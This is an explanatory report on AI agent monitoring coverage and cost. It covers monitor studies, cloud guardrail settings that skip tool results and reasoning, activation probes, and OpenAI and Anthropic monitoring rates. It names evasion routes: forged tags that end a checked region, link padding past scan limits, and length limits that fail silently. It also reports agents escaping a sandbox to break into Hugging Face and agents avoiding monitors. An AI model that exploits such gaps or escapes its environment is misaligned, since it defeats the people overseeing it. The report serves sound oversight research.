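In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) replaced the transcript with a ledger, a structured list of facts. In their tests, an agent reads a user's emails to work out what she owes her friends, then pays them. In some harmful versions, it sends money to an address that is one letter off, or pays from the dining budget when the user has allowed only the resort budget. They paired each harmful session with a nearly identical harmless one, lengthened both with searches of emails and files, some to more than 50,000 tokens, and tested seven Claude models.

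The monitor scored each session from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues measured the suspicion gap, which is the average score of harmful sessions minus that of harmless ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the whole transcript, the gap fell to about zero for the longest transcripts. Beyond 30,000 tokens, some monitors gave harmless sessions higher scores than harmful ones. With the ledger, Sonnet 4.5 kept a gap above 1.5 for most types of violation. The ledger helped the weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, much less on the harder types.

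This comparison gives the ledger an advantage because Yang and colleagues gave the model that built it separate instructions for each type of violation, specifying which facts to extract. The ordinary monitor had only general instructions to look for behaviour that would concern the user. Xu's experiment shows how much one specific instruction can affect a monitor's performance without any change to the input. A deployer rarely knows in advance which violation to look for.

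The ledger also avoided a problem unrelated to length. When an agent split a large payment into several smaller ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess any of the transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it misread the request as one for help with money laundering. It did not refuse when asked for a neutral list of facts, but the second model sometimes failed to detect from that list that anything was wrong.

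*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loss by keeping the transcript. One model compresses it into 16 vectors (lists of numbers that people can't read), and another model judges the full transcript with these vectors attached, because compression discards details that the judgment may need. TRACE was the most accurate method on three safety benchmarks with each of four underlying models, beating strong alternatives by up to 12.6 percentage points. When Hong and colleagues replaced the learned tokens that produce the vectors with random ones, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 91.6% to 70.8%.

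TRACE doesn't reduce how much a deployer has to process, because both of its models read the whole transcript. Its comparison with a rival method, MAGE, is still relevant to running summaries. MAGE keeps a fixed-size text memory that it updates during the session, so it can drop details before it's clear that they matter. As the context grew from almost nothing to more than 8,000 words, the safety rate on the LongSafety benchmark fell from 78% to 55% with MAGE and from 79% to 76% with TRACE. The memory may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods differ in other ways, and 8,000 words is short for an agent's session.

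### Checking only selected actions

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tried to reduce how much their auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reads by placing a cheaper gate, a set of fixed rules, in front of it. Some rules match a single action, such as a certain type of command, and others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out. When a rule matches, the auditor reads the agent's recent history and judges the action before the agent can carry it out. One "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones flag the run.

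They replayed recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. The test set had 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones.

| What the auditor checked | Unsafe runs caught | False positive rate | Checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the original gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

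The tuned gate cut tokens by 69% but missed ten unsafe runs that full auditing caught. The gate caught 59 unsafe runs in total and full auditing caught 66, so the gate must also have caught three that full auditing missed. In five of the ten missed runs, the gate skipped the action that showed the run was unsafe, such as a software upgrade or a browser click, so the auditor never checked it. In the other five, the auditor checked the relevant actions but judged them too mildly.

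The original gate sent the auditor every action that could change something or send information out. It made about four fifths as many checks as full auditing and caught fewer than half as many unsafe runs. A language model then revised the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed and falsely flagged runs. Afterwards the gate caught nearly twice as many unsafe runs with about a third of the checks. Zhang and colleagues changed the instructions along with the rules, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better selection of actions to check.

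In each round they accepted a revision only if it raised

J = recall − false positive rate − λ · C/C₀

C is the number of tokens used per run, C₀ is that number before tuning, and λ is the weight given to token use. With λ set to 0.1, saving half the original tokens counted as much as gaining five percentage points of recall.

The loss in detection depends heavily on what counts as a detection. The model's provider refused some audit requests because the transcripts contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Fourteen of the tuned gate's 59 detections rested on refusals alone. If refusals were not counted, its recall would be at least 55.6%, compared with at least 64.2% for full auditing. Full auditing's advantage disappears if three "suspicious" verdicts no longer flag a run, with the tuned gate catching 63.0% and full auditing 61.7%. This is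 plausibly because an auditor that checks every action has more chances to reach three such verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated two systems of cooperating agents, with ten attacks and ten harmless runs in each. The gate caught every attack in both, with no false alarms, and saved 82% and 86% of the tokens. Full auditing also had a perfect score, so these tests were probably too easy to show how much the gate weakens detection.

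### Truncation and summaries at a fixed budget

A deployer that wants to save money quickly would probably give the monitor only the last part of each transcript or a summary written by a cheap model. But no published experiment seems to have tested the same monitor on both full transcripts and versions of them truncated or summarised to a fixed number of tokens.

Such a test would be easier with transcripts that show where the harm begins. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) provides 9,429 runs of coding agents and marks the step at which the violation starts in every harmful run. The paper uses these marks to measure how soon a monitor raises an alarm, but researchers could also use them to check whether a cut had removed the start of the violation. The runs average fewer than 13 steps, though, so they would reveal little about long sessions.

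The effect of truncation should also depend on when the monitor runs. A monitor that runs at every step and always receives the newest step will receive the harmful one, even if truncation removes the earlier context. A monitor that runs only once, at the end, on the last five steps may never receive the harmful step.

Some studies cut text without measuring the effect on a safety monitor. *StopLoss* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether an agent will fail at its task. When the input exceeds 1,600 tokens, the system removes text from the middle. The rival methods received the same shortened text, so the comparison is fair but does not show the effect of the cut. The system in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) fits a run into a fixed number of characters by selecting evidence within each step, and truncates only if the result is still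 too long. It judges the quality of agents' work, and the evidence of harmful behaviour may look different.

Research on agents' own memory gives some hints about how summaries might affect monitors. *BudgetBench* (2026) says the main weakness of truncation is that it loses older, possibly decisive evidence, and warns that summaries can drift from the original. In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), agents worked longer when they received summaries of their earlier steps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they averaged 52 turns, compared with 44 when the system only hid old tool results. The paper suggests that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop. Summaries might hide signs of harm from a monitor in the same way, but this is an untested guess.

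### Selecting evidence and cutting blindly

Unlike truncation, which keeps text based on its position, the successful methods choose text based on its content. In an invented example, a session has ten equal parts, and one of them, equally likely to be any of the ten, contains a harmful action. The monitor catches the harm 90% of the time when it reads only the right part, but 50% of the time when it reads the whole session at once. If the deployer keeps only the last part, the monitor catches the harm 9% of the time. If a selector instead chooses one part and finds the right one 80% of the time, the monitor reads the same amount of text but catches the harm 72% of the time, which is better than a full reading.

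Selection has a cost of its own, because something has to look at the whole transcript first.

| Method | What the judging model reads | Does a model read the whole transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| Extract-and-evaluate (Arike and colleagues) | The main task and selected excerpts | Yes, the extracting model |
| Ledger (Yang and colleagues) | A list of facts | Yes, the model that builds the ledger |
| TRACE (Hong and colleagues) | The full transcript and a compressed version | Yes, both models |
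| Gated audit (Zhang and colleagues) | Recent history, at selected actions | No, fixed rules do the selecting |

Only the gated audit clearly reduces the total amount that models read, and on the benchmark it caught fewer unsafe runs than the full check it replaced. Monitors often do better with less to read, but the methods that show this read at least as much in total as before, so they don't support cuts made to save money.

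The long-transcript results suggest that a monitor could instead read everything in pieces. In the invented example, a monitor that reads all ten parts separately could catch 90%, for about the price of one full reading. But it would have ten chances to raise a false alarm. With a 2% false positive rate per part and independent errors, it would flag about 18% of harmless sessions, so the deployer would have to set a stricter threshold and lose some recall. It would also miss harm visible only from reading two distant parts together.

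A monitor can read all the relevant evidence and still misjudge it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) reports that monitors generally did better when their input was organised around the agent's behaviour and the evidence for it, but that better retrieval of evidence sometimes came with a worse understanding of the agent's decisions. This fits the five runs in which Zhang's auditor saw the relevant actions but judged them too mildly.

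### Testing again after a change

Researchers in these studies tested each version of a monitor because they wanted to compare versions. A deployer that shortens a monitor's input doesn't have that reason to test again, but the results show why it should. After tuning, Zhang's gate caught 95.0% of the unsafe runs that the researchers had used for tuning. It caught 78.0% in a second set, with a false positive rate of 24.2%, and 72.8% in the final test, with a false positive rate of 5.9%. A deployer that had checked only the first set would have greatly overestimated how many unsafe runs the gate would catch. If it had checked only the second, it might have abandoned the gate because of the false alarms.

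Changing the length of a monitor's input may also make its old threshold unsuitable. When Yang and colleagues lengthened harmless sessions, monitors sometimes rated them as more suspicious, so a threshold that suits short inputs may produce many false alarms on long ones. A monitor's instructions also affect how well it detects attacks. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.99 on prompt injections, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, about chance. A deployer that drops the agent's actions from the input and rewrites the instructions to match has in effect built a new monitor.

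A useful test needs sessions as long as real ones, with harm in the parts that the deployer plans to remove. If the remaining text contains all the evidence, the monitor will appear to detect just as much harm after the cut. Anthropic's comparison on 52 real cases, described in the first section, is a rare example of a developer testing different inputs for a monitor in actual use, but 52 cases are too few to measure small losses in detection.

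### Limits of the experiments

Almost all the harm in these studies is artificial. Researchers inserted commands into harmless transcripts, generated violations from templates or gave agents harmful orders. Zhang and colleagues came closest to ordinary misbehaviour, since their benchmark includes harm from careless work on innocent tasks. But they excluded runs on which the benchmark's two safety labels disagreed, and those runs were probably harder to judge.

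The studies also cover few models, and developers have since replaced many of them. Arike and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as monitors, and Xu's nine models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may handle long inputs better. But Arike and colleagues expect cost to keep weaker models in use as monitors, and in their tests weaker monitors gained more from selective reading.

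Of the studies that varied length, only Martin and Roger tested transcripts as long as those that coding agents often produce. Each of their attacks took up a short stretch of the transcript, and harm spread over a whole session might be harder to find.

None of the experiments involved a deployer paying for its own monitoring. The researchers could choose inputs to improve detection. Even Zhang and colleagues, who did count cost, set its weight λ themselves, whereas a deployer would choose its own. In the previous section's terms, a deployer that bears only half of the loss would give recall half as much weight relative to cost, which is the same as doubling λ. Tuning would then favour rules that skip more actions, and the deployer could accurately describe the result as optimised.

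## What guardrails cost and how much they read

A deployer that doesn't want to build its own monitor can buy guardrails from cloud companies. These services check the text going into or coming out of a model and block whatever breaks the customer's rules. Guardrails do less than the monitors in the experiments. They look for particular kinds of text, such as hate speech, personal data or prompt injections, and mostly don't judge whether an agent is doing what its user asked. But the companies publish prices, limits and instructions, so anyone can work out what an ordinary deployer saves by checking less.

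### The price of a full check

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers many developers' models through its Bedrock service and sells filters for them called Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's price page, *Amazon Bedrock*, content filters cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units. A text unit holds up to 1,000 characters, and AWS rounds up, so it bills a 5,600-character text as 6 units. AWS charges separately for each type of filter, so a customer that also blocks chosen topics and detects personal data pays $0.40 per 1,000 units in total.

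Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety includes Prompt Shields, which looks for attacks in a user's prompt and accompanying documents. Microsoft bills by the text record, which holds up to 1,000 characters, according to its *Azure AI Content Safety*. Turbo360's guide to managing Azure costs gives a price of $0.38 per 1,000 records, as does a sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*. Neither source is Microsoft's own price list, so this price is less certain than the others. Google's service, Model Armor, is free for the first 2 million tokens a month and costs $0.10 for each further million, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor*.

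Suppose an agent sends its model a 100,000-character prompt that includes instructions, earlier messages, tool results and the user's last message, which is 500 characters long. At four characters per token, the prompt has about 25,000 tokens. The table ignores Google's free allowance.

| Service | Price per million tokens | Full prompt | Last message only | A million full prompts | A million last messages |
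|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock content filters | $0.60 | 1.5 cents | 0.015 cents | $15,000 | $150 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | $1.52 | 3.8 cents | 0.038 cents | $38,000 | $380 |
| Google Model Armor | $0.10 | 0.25 cents | 0.00125 cents | $2,500 | $12.50 |

Checking only the last message cuts the cost by at least 99% with all three services. An agent sends a new prompt after every round of tool results, so at 50 prompts per session, a million prompts is only 20,000 sessions.

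Whether $15,000 matters depends on what the deployer pays for the model. On Bedrock, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5.50 per million input tokens, so reading a million of these prompts costs $137,500, and the content filters add 11%. The model's price drops to $0.55 for cached text, but AWS lists no such discount for guardrails. If nearly the whole prompt is cached, the filters cost slightly more than the model's reading. With GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.22 per million input tokens, the filters cost almost three times as much as the model's reading even without a cache. Caching makes it cheaper to reread a transcript with a language model, as the example of full rereading showed, but here it makes the guardrail a larger part of the bill and a more obvious place to save.

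A guardrail can also save a little money, because AWS doesn't charge for the model when the guardrail blocks a prompt (AWS, *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*). At GPT-5.6 Sol's uncached price, though, the filters would have to block about one prompt in nine to cover their cost, and few deployers are likely to block that many.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% price cut for content filters, so the full check in the example used to cost 7.5 cents. The price page also lists gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model for checking text against a written policy, at $0.07 per million input tokens. It could read the whole prompt for less than 0.2 cents, plus the cost of its answer. A deployer that finds the content filters too expensive could therefore use this model instead of cutting the input, but it would have to test whether the model catches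 as much.

### Advice to check less

AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* shows customers how to mark the parts of a prompt that the guardrail should check, so that it ignores the rest. For a chatbot, AWS suggests checking only the user's newest message, because the developer wrote the standing instructions and the guardrail may already have checked earlier messages. AWS lists "improving performance, and reducing costs" among the benefits. Because AWS charges by the text unit, this advice reduces its revenue on each request, though it may also win customers who would otherwise buy no guardrail.

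The advice is reasonable for a chatbot. If the guardrail checked each message when it arrived, rechecking it at every turn would find little except harm spread over several messages. The advice suits agents less well. In its other example, AWS assumes that search results come from trusted documentation, but an agent may read web pages and emails written by strangers, which is where prompt injections come from.

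Even if a customer leaves everything unmarked, a guardrail used through Converse, one of Bedrock's programming interfaces, skips some of the text when a model uses tools. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, it does not evaluate the tools' results, their descriptions or the arguments that the model passes to them. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 characters in the example are tool results. The "full" check then reads 10,000 characters and costs 0.15 cents. To have the rest checked, the customer must send it to the guardrail in separate requests. Guardrails also skip the model's written reasoning, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. These gaps lower the deployer's bill, but they come from the product's design, and a deployer that hasn't read the documentation may not know about them.

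A developer who marks one passage in a Converse request to make sure the guardrail reads it also turns off most checks on the rest of the request, perhaps without intending to. Once any passage is marked, the guardrail skips all the unmarked ones, although a word filter, which is free, may still read them.

Bedrock customers can see how much text the guardrail skipped by turning on tracing, which reports the number of characters checked and the total. In AWS's example these are 39 and 72, an input coverage of 54%. A deployer could add up these numbers over a month and show them to its own customers, so it is realistic for those customers to ask how much text the guardrail read. But AWS doesn't explain whether the total includes tool results. If the total excludes them, an agent could have a reported coverage of 100% even though the guardrail skipped most of what the agent read.

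Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a setting that makes the guardrail check only the latest user message. According to *BedrockGuardrailConfig*, this "can improve performance and reduce costs in multi-turn conversations". The setting is off by default. When it is on, the toolkit finds the last message with the user's own text or images, even if tool results came after it. In a task with 50 tool calls, the guardrail would therefore check the same instruction about 50 times and skip the tool results, which are the only new text the agent receives.

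Partial checking also allows a new kind of attack. A user who guesses the tag that ends the checked part of a prompt can write that tag and put a harmful instruction after it, which the guardrail won't check. AWS recommends using a new random tag for every request to prevent this.

The team that builds an application doesn't always control these settings. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes how an administrator can impose one guardrail on all of an organisation's accounts. In "Comprehensive" mode, the guardrail applies to everything, whatever the developers have marked, and AWS calls this "the safer default" for administrators who don't want to rely on them. "Selective" mode is for administrators who trust the developers and "want to reduce unnecessary guardrail processing". An administrator can already set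 a minimum input that the team running the agent can't lower. But the administrator works for the deployer, so this protects the company from its own teams more than it protects outsiders.

### Defaults in other software

Some companies send their requests through a gateway, a program that sits between their applications and the models and can call a guardrail. Gateways differ in what they pass on. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails* describes a plugin that checks only the input by default, and customers can limit it further to the user's own text. The gateway in agentgateway's *Bedrock Guardrails* reads the system prompt, ordinary messages and tool results by default, but not the arguments of tool calls. Maxim AI's *Google Model Armor Guardrails with Bifrost* describes a third gateway, which lets customers set a sampling rate for busy endpoints so that only some requests are checked. Two companies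 could both report using Bedrock Guardrails but give it quite different text to read.

Some of these differences have nothing to do with money. The bug report *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message* describes two plugins for Drupal, free software for building websites, that received the whole chat but read only its last message. A user could ask a forbidden question, follow it with a harmless one, and pass the check. A programming oversight seems the most likely explanation.

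### Text over the limit

Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a limit of 10,000 characters per prompt for Prompt Shields. A longer prompt produces an error, according to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*. Developers will notice the error, and they can either split the example prompt into ten pieces and check each one, which still costs 3.8 cents, or send only the last 10,000 characters, which costs 90% less and takes less code. A gateway called AISIX splits long prompts for its customers. According to its documentation, *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, it never truncates text and checks every piece in a separate call.

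Model Armor handles long text differently, and Google has changed the rules more than once. In an older version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the limit for detecting prompt injections was 2,000 tokens. Beyond a filter's limit, detection became less accurate "but no error is returned". That limit is 8% of the example prompt, so a deployer could have paid for a check of the whole text without being warned that the service had examined most of it poorly or not at all. In a later version, the limit is 10,000 tokens. If a text is too long and the filter finds nothing, the service now warns the deployer by returning "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of "NO_MATCH_FOUND".

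The current limit, according to Google Cloud, is 65,536 tokens, which is 33 times the first limit and more than enough for the example. It is still too low to check in one pass the coding sessions of over 500,000 tokens that Martin and Roger had in mind. Google also offers a streaming mode with no limit. In this product, at least, the amount of text the service can read has grown quickly, and deployers can more easily see when it skipped something.

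The deployer must still decide what to do with the warning. If its program blocks only prompts for which Model Armor finds a match, a skipped prompt goes through just like a clean one. Model Armor also doesn't scan files larger than 4 megabytes, and it scans only the first 256 web addresses in each prompt or response, so an attacker could put 256 harmless links in front of a dangerous one.

Limits on speed, like limits on length, can reduce how much a guardrail reads. AWS raised the maximum for some filters to 200 text units per second (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits*, 2025). At that rate, a customer could check two of the 100,000-character prompts each second. If it checked only the last messages, it could check 50 a second, the limit on calls. A busy deployer might shorten its input to stay under the quota, even if it doesn't mind the price.

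A deployer can stay under a quota by checking output less often, without leaving any of it out. HKU SPACE's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*, a repost of an AWS article, describes a team of 15 developers whose coding assistant kept stopping with errors. By default, Bedrock checked the assistant's output every 50 characters, so a function of 5,000 characters needed 100 checks. Checking every 1,000 characters would need five checks and cover the same text, though the guardrail would take longer to stop harmful output.

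### How many deployers check less

AWS and Strands Agents both give the cost of checking as a reason to check less, so they evidently expect some customers to care about it. Their documents don't show how many customers follow the advice, or whether those who do would have checked everything at a lower price. No survey of deployers seems to have covered either question. AWS could probably answer the first by publishing what share of characters its guardrails check, but it has no comparable record of its customers' motives.

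Outsiders would have trouble inferring those motives from the settings, because experts also recommend selective monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to keep useful logs, "not every reasoning step and tool call", and to concentrate monitoring on high-stakes uses such as compliance checks on loans. A company that took this advice and a company that only wanted a smaller bill could choose the same settings for an agent that summarises meetings, but they would monitor an agent that handles loans differently.

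### Cheap checks before expensive ones

The strongest evidence against a lasting cost problem comes from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check another model's output for violations of written rules. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the classifiers' overhead fell from 23% to about 1% when Anthropic switched to tiered monitoring, which puts a lightweight check before the expensive one.

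The arithmetic is simple. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂ and the first passes on a share f of the traffic, then

average cost = c₁ + f · c₂

Suppose c₂ is 23% of the model's own computation, c₁ is 0.5% and f is 2%. The checks then add 0.96% on average. These values of c₁ and f are invented, but they show that a saving of this size requires a first check that is selective and uses very little computation.

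If the first check catches 95% of harmful cases and the second catches 90% of the harmful cases the first one flags, together they catch 85.5%. The second check would catch 90% if it read everything. A deployer can estimate this loss by also sending a random 1% of the unflagged traffic to the second check, which adds about 0.23% to the cost. Because harm is rare, only a deployer with a lot of traffic would get a useful estimate in a reasonable time.

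Tiering takes away most of the reason to cut what monitors read any further. Halving what a monitor reads might save a deployer about 9% of its total computing costs when monitoring adds 23%, but at most half a percent when monitoring adds 1%. Only deployers with a tiered system benefit, though, and Srikumar and Nguyen say that most companies haven't made the necessary investment in engineering. The 1% figure also comes only from Anthropic's classifiers for one kind of harm. A first check that uses little compute may not exist for harm that becomes visible only over a long agent session.

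### Probes that read every token

An activation probe is a still cheaper kind of check. When a language model reads or writes a token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the token in its context. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers directly, without a second model that reads the text. In the simplest version its score for a token is

score = σ(w · h + b)

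where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers choose w and b by training the probe on examples that they have labelled as harmful or harmless.

The monitored model has to compute h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) needs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations per token. If h has 8,192 entries, the probe needs about 16,000, around a ten-millionth as many. It can therefore score every token the model processes, including the tool results and written reasoning that Bedrock's guardrails leave out. The activations for a new token already depend on the text before it, so the probe doesn't have to reread anything, and its total computation grows only in proportion to the length of a session.

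A deployer could reach 100% input coverage with a probe for almost no money, but the probe could still miss harm. It can use only the information that the activations contain in a simple form. If an injected instruction looks like part of the agent's normal work, the activations may look normal too. Long sessions also cause more false alarms. If a probe wrongly flags one token in a million, and these errors are independent, it flags about 39% of harmless sessions of 500,000 tokens. The deployer would have to combine the scores of many tokens, or use the probe as a first tier and have a language model read the sessions it flags. Reading each flagged session would cost as much as before, so the deployer could still be tempted to shorten what the model reads.

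A probe also needs access to the model's activations, and a company that rents a model through a cloud service normally receives only the model's text. To use a probe, the company must either have the model's developer run it or switch to an open model on its own machines. If the developer runs the probe, the company no longer decides how much it reads, and has no reason to want it to read less unless the developer passes on the cost.

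## What developers and outside reviewers report about coverage

OpenAI and Anthropic both run agents for their own staff, so each pays for its monitoring and decides how much the monitor reads. Both have published figures on how much internal traffic they monitor, and METR has tested parts of both systems. OpenAI's figure is much higher than METR's, but the two figures cover different traffic in different months.

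### OpenAI's 99.9% and the reviewers' 75 to 94%

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, using its most capable models. The monitor was then GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it received everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and written reasoning. The remaining traffic came mostly from custom or local setups, which OpenAI said it was working to include. If this account was accurate, OpenAI was saving almost nothing on its coding agents by shortening what the monitor read.

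The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August and published a summary on 22 October. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on models that matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

| | OpenAI's figure | METR and Redwood's estimate |
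|---|---|---|
| Date of the system | March 2026 | Up to 21 July 2026 |
| Traffic | Internal coding | Internal agents of all kinds |
| Models | No limit stated | At least as powerful as GPT-5.5 |
| What it counts | Monitored traffic | Traffic eligible for monitoring |
| Result | 99.9% | 75% to 94% |

Both figures could be right. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 agent sessions are coding sessions, and OpenAI monitors 799 of those and none of the other 200. It would then cover 99.9% of its coding traffic and 79.9% of its agent traffic.

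OpenAI left one important kind of session unmonitored. In July, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article in a Spanish-language technology publication, reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on that evaluation. The March figure could have been accurate without reflecting this gap, because an evaluation of this kind is not ordinary coding traffic.

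Monitors may also not read all eligible traffic. METR and Redwood found that about 10% of eligible traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The gap came from a checking schedule that skipped some points in a session, not from a sampling rate. If the same share of all eligible traffic went unreviewed, the monitor would have read about 68% to 85% of the agent traffic in the estimate, but nobody has published that figure.

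This second gap is harder to reconcile with the March figure because it is in the coding traffic that OpenAI said it monitored almost completely. The gap may have opened after March. If it already existed, OpenAI may have counted a session as monitored even when the monitor missed part of it.

The reviewers' estimate spans 19 percentage points, even though they had unusually good access. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could consult OpenAI's internal code, its documents and some of its technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers had no right to disclose what it removed.

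METR and Redwood also found several ways agents could have avoided monitoring. OpenAI first told them it had fixed all of these in its production safeguards, but METR corrected its summary on 29 October because one fix was still in progress. The reviewers have not verified the fixes.

### OpenAI's system since October

On 29 October OpenAI described a much larger system, which uses tiered monitoring with four stages. Each stage uses more computation than the one before.

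| Stage | What it examines | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | The model's activations | Monitored traffic, except frontier training runs and internal Codex use |
| Reviewing model | Recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use | Whatever the probes flag, a random 5% of the rest, and all the traffic that skips the probes |
| Investigating agent | The agent's whole history; it can also run code | Whatever the reviewing model flags |
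| Automated investigation | The transcript together with network logs and other records | Suspicious cases from sensitive work such as training, evaluations and internal Codex use |

OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms. It doesn't yet know whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewing model the random 5%. This sample catches little harm directly. If the probes flag 80% of harmful activity, the sample raises the share that reaches the reviewing model to only 81%. It is more useful for estimating how much the probes miss. If the reviewing model finds ten harmful cases in the sample, the probes have probably missed about 200, although with only ten finds the true number could easily be 100 or 350. The estimate also leaves out any cases the reviewing model fails to recognise.

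Frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for completed tasks, and internal Codex traffic go straight to the reviewing model. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. Perhaps the probes would flag so much of this traffic that they would save little. OpenAI therefore uses the more expensive check for some of its riskiest traffic.

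For the same two kinds of traffic, the reviewing model runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its history. An agent's context window holds a limited amount of text, so in a long session the agent replaces its earlier work with a summary. The reviewing model gets the same context as the agent, so a review run only after the summary would miss the details left out of it. A turn can also last for hours, and OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

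The investigating agent can read across several context windows, but it starts only after the reviewing model flags something. The schedule may therefore still miss a harmful task that an agent spreads over three windows, if each window looks harmless on its own.

OpenAI reports fuller monitoring for its most capable models. According to Diario TI, the company monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic, but only most of the work of other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI monitors all frontier training runs and evaluations, along with internal Codex use, but does not mention that coverage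 of some models is partial. METR and Redwood's review ended before OpenAI published any of these figures, so there is no published outside check of them.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted OpenAI's security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In the real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after that point. OpenAI ran the replay itself and knew what had happened, so the replay is a weaker test than a new incident would be. In September, the monitors caught a real escape within 15 minutes during a training run, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

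Alerts on other traffic may wait much longer. Because of false alarms, OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for frontier training. For most other traffic, it sends pages only during working hours. If those take up 40 of the week's 168 hours, an alert raised at a random time has about a three in four chance of falling outside them. OpenAI has switched off pages for internal Codex use, so full coverage of that traffic doesn't mean a person will look at a serious alert soon. Staff attention seems to be scarcer here than computation.

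### What OpenAI's monitoring covers for customers

OpenAI runs a version of the system on customers' tool use with models that have crossed its critical threshold for cybersecurity risk. It covers tool requests sent through the Responses API but not those sent through the Chat Completions API. OpenAI also honours agreements to keep none of a customer's data, which can limit how much context the monitor has.

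In this version, OpenAI's staff don't routinely receive flagged cases. The system can pause the conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. NDTV Profit attributes the changes to technical limitations and privacy requirements, not to cost.

A deployer that relies on OpenAI's monitoring needs to know these details. Two companies could use the same model for the same work, but one could have no such monitoring because its programmers chose the other interface. Like the two financiers in the economic theory, that company could be relying on checks that nobody makes.

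### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic uses two monitors to read different parts of its internal traffic after the fact. Its August 2026 Risk Report gives the following rates, as summarised by ai.rud.is.

| Internal traffic | Monitoring model | What it reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Opus 4.6 | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | Output only | 5% |
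| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The monitor reads a larger share of the text than the 25% sampling rate. Anthropic reports that roughly half of the tokens from agent software reach the prompt-and-output monitor at some point. This is probably because an agent's prompt usually repeats the session so far, so when the monitor reads one call, it also reads what came before it. In a session with four consequential calls, spaced evenly and sampled independently at 25%, the monitor would read about 49% of the text on average. With twelve such calls, it would read about 76%. In both cases, it would most often miss the end of the session.

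Anthropic's overall traffic coverage depends on how much traffic falls into each row, so none of these rates gives it alone. If consequential coding calls made up half of all calls and other tool use 30%, the prompt-and-output monitor would sample about 12.6% of calls. If those shares were 10% and 60%, it would sample about 2.6%. According to a later comparison of three developers in Diario TI (2026), Anthropic says that most of its high-risk internal use takes place where it has monitoring, but it has not published a percentage.

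After the monitors run, another automated stage removes false positives and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers for manual review. A higher sampling rate would produce more flags, so Anthropic would need a stricter filter or more reviewers.

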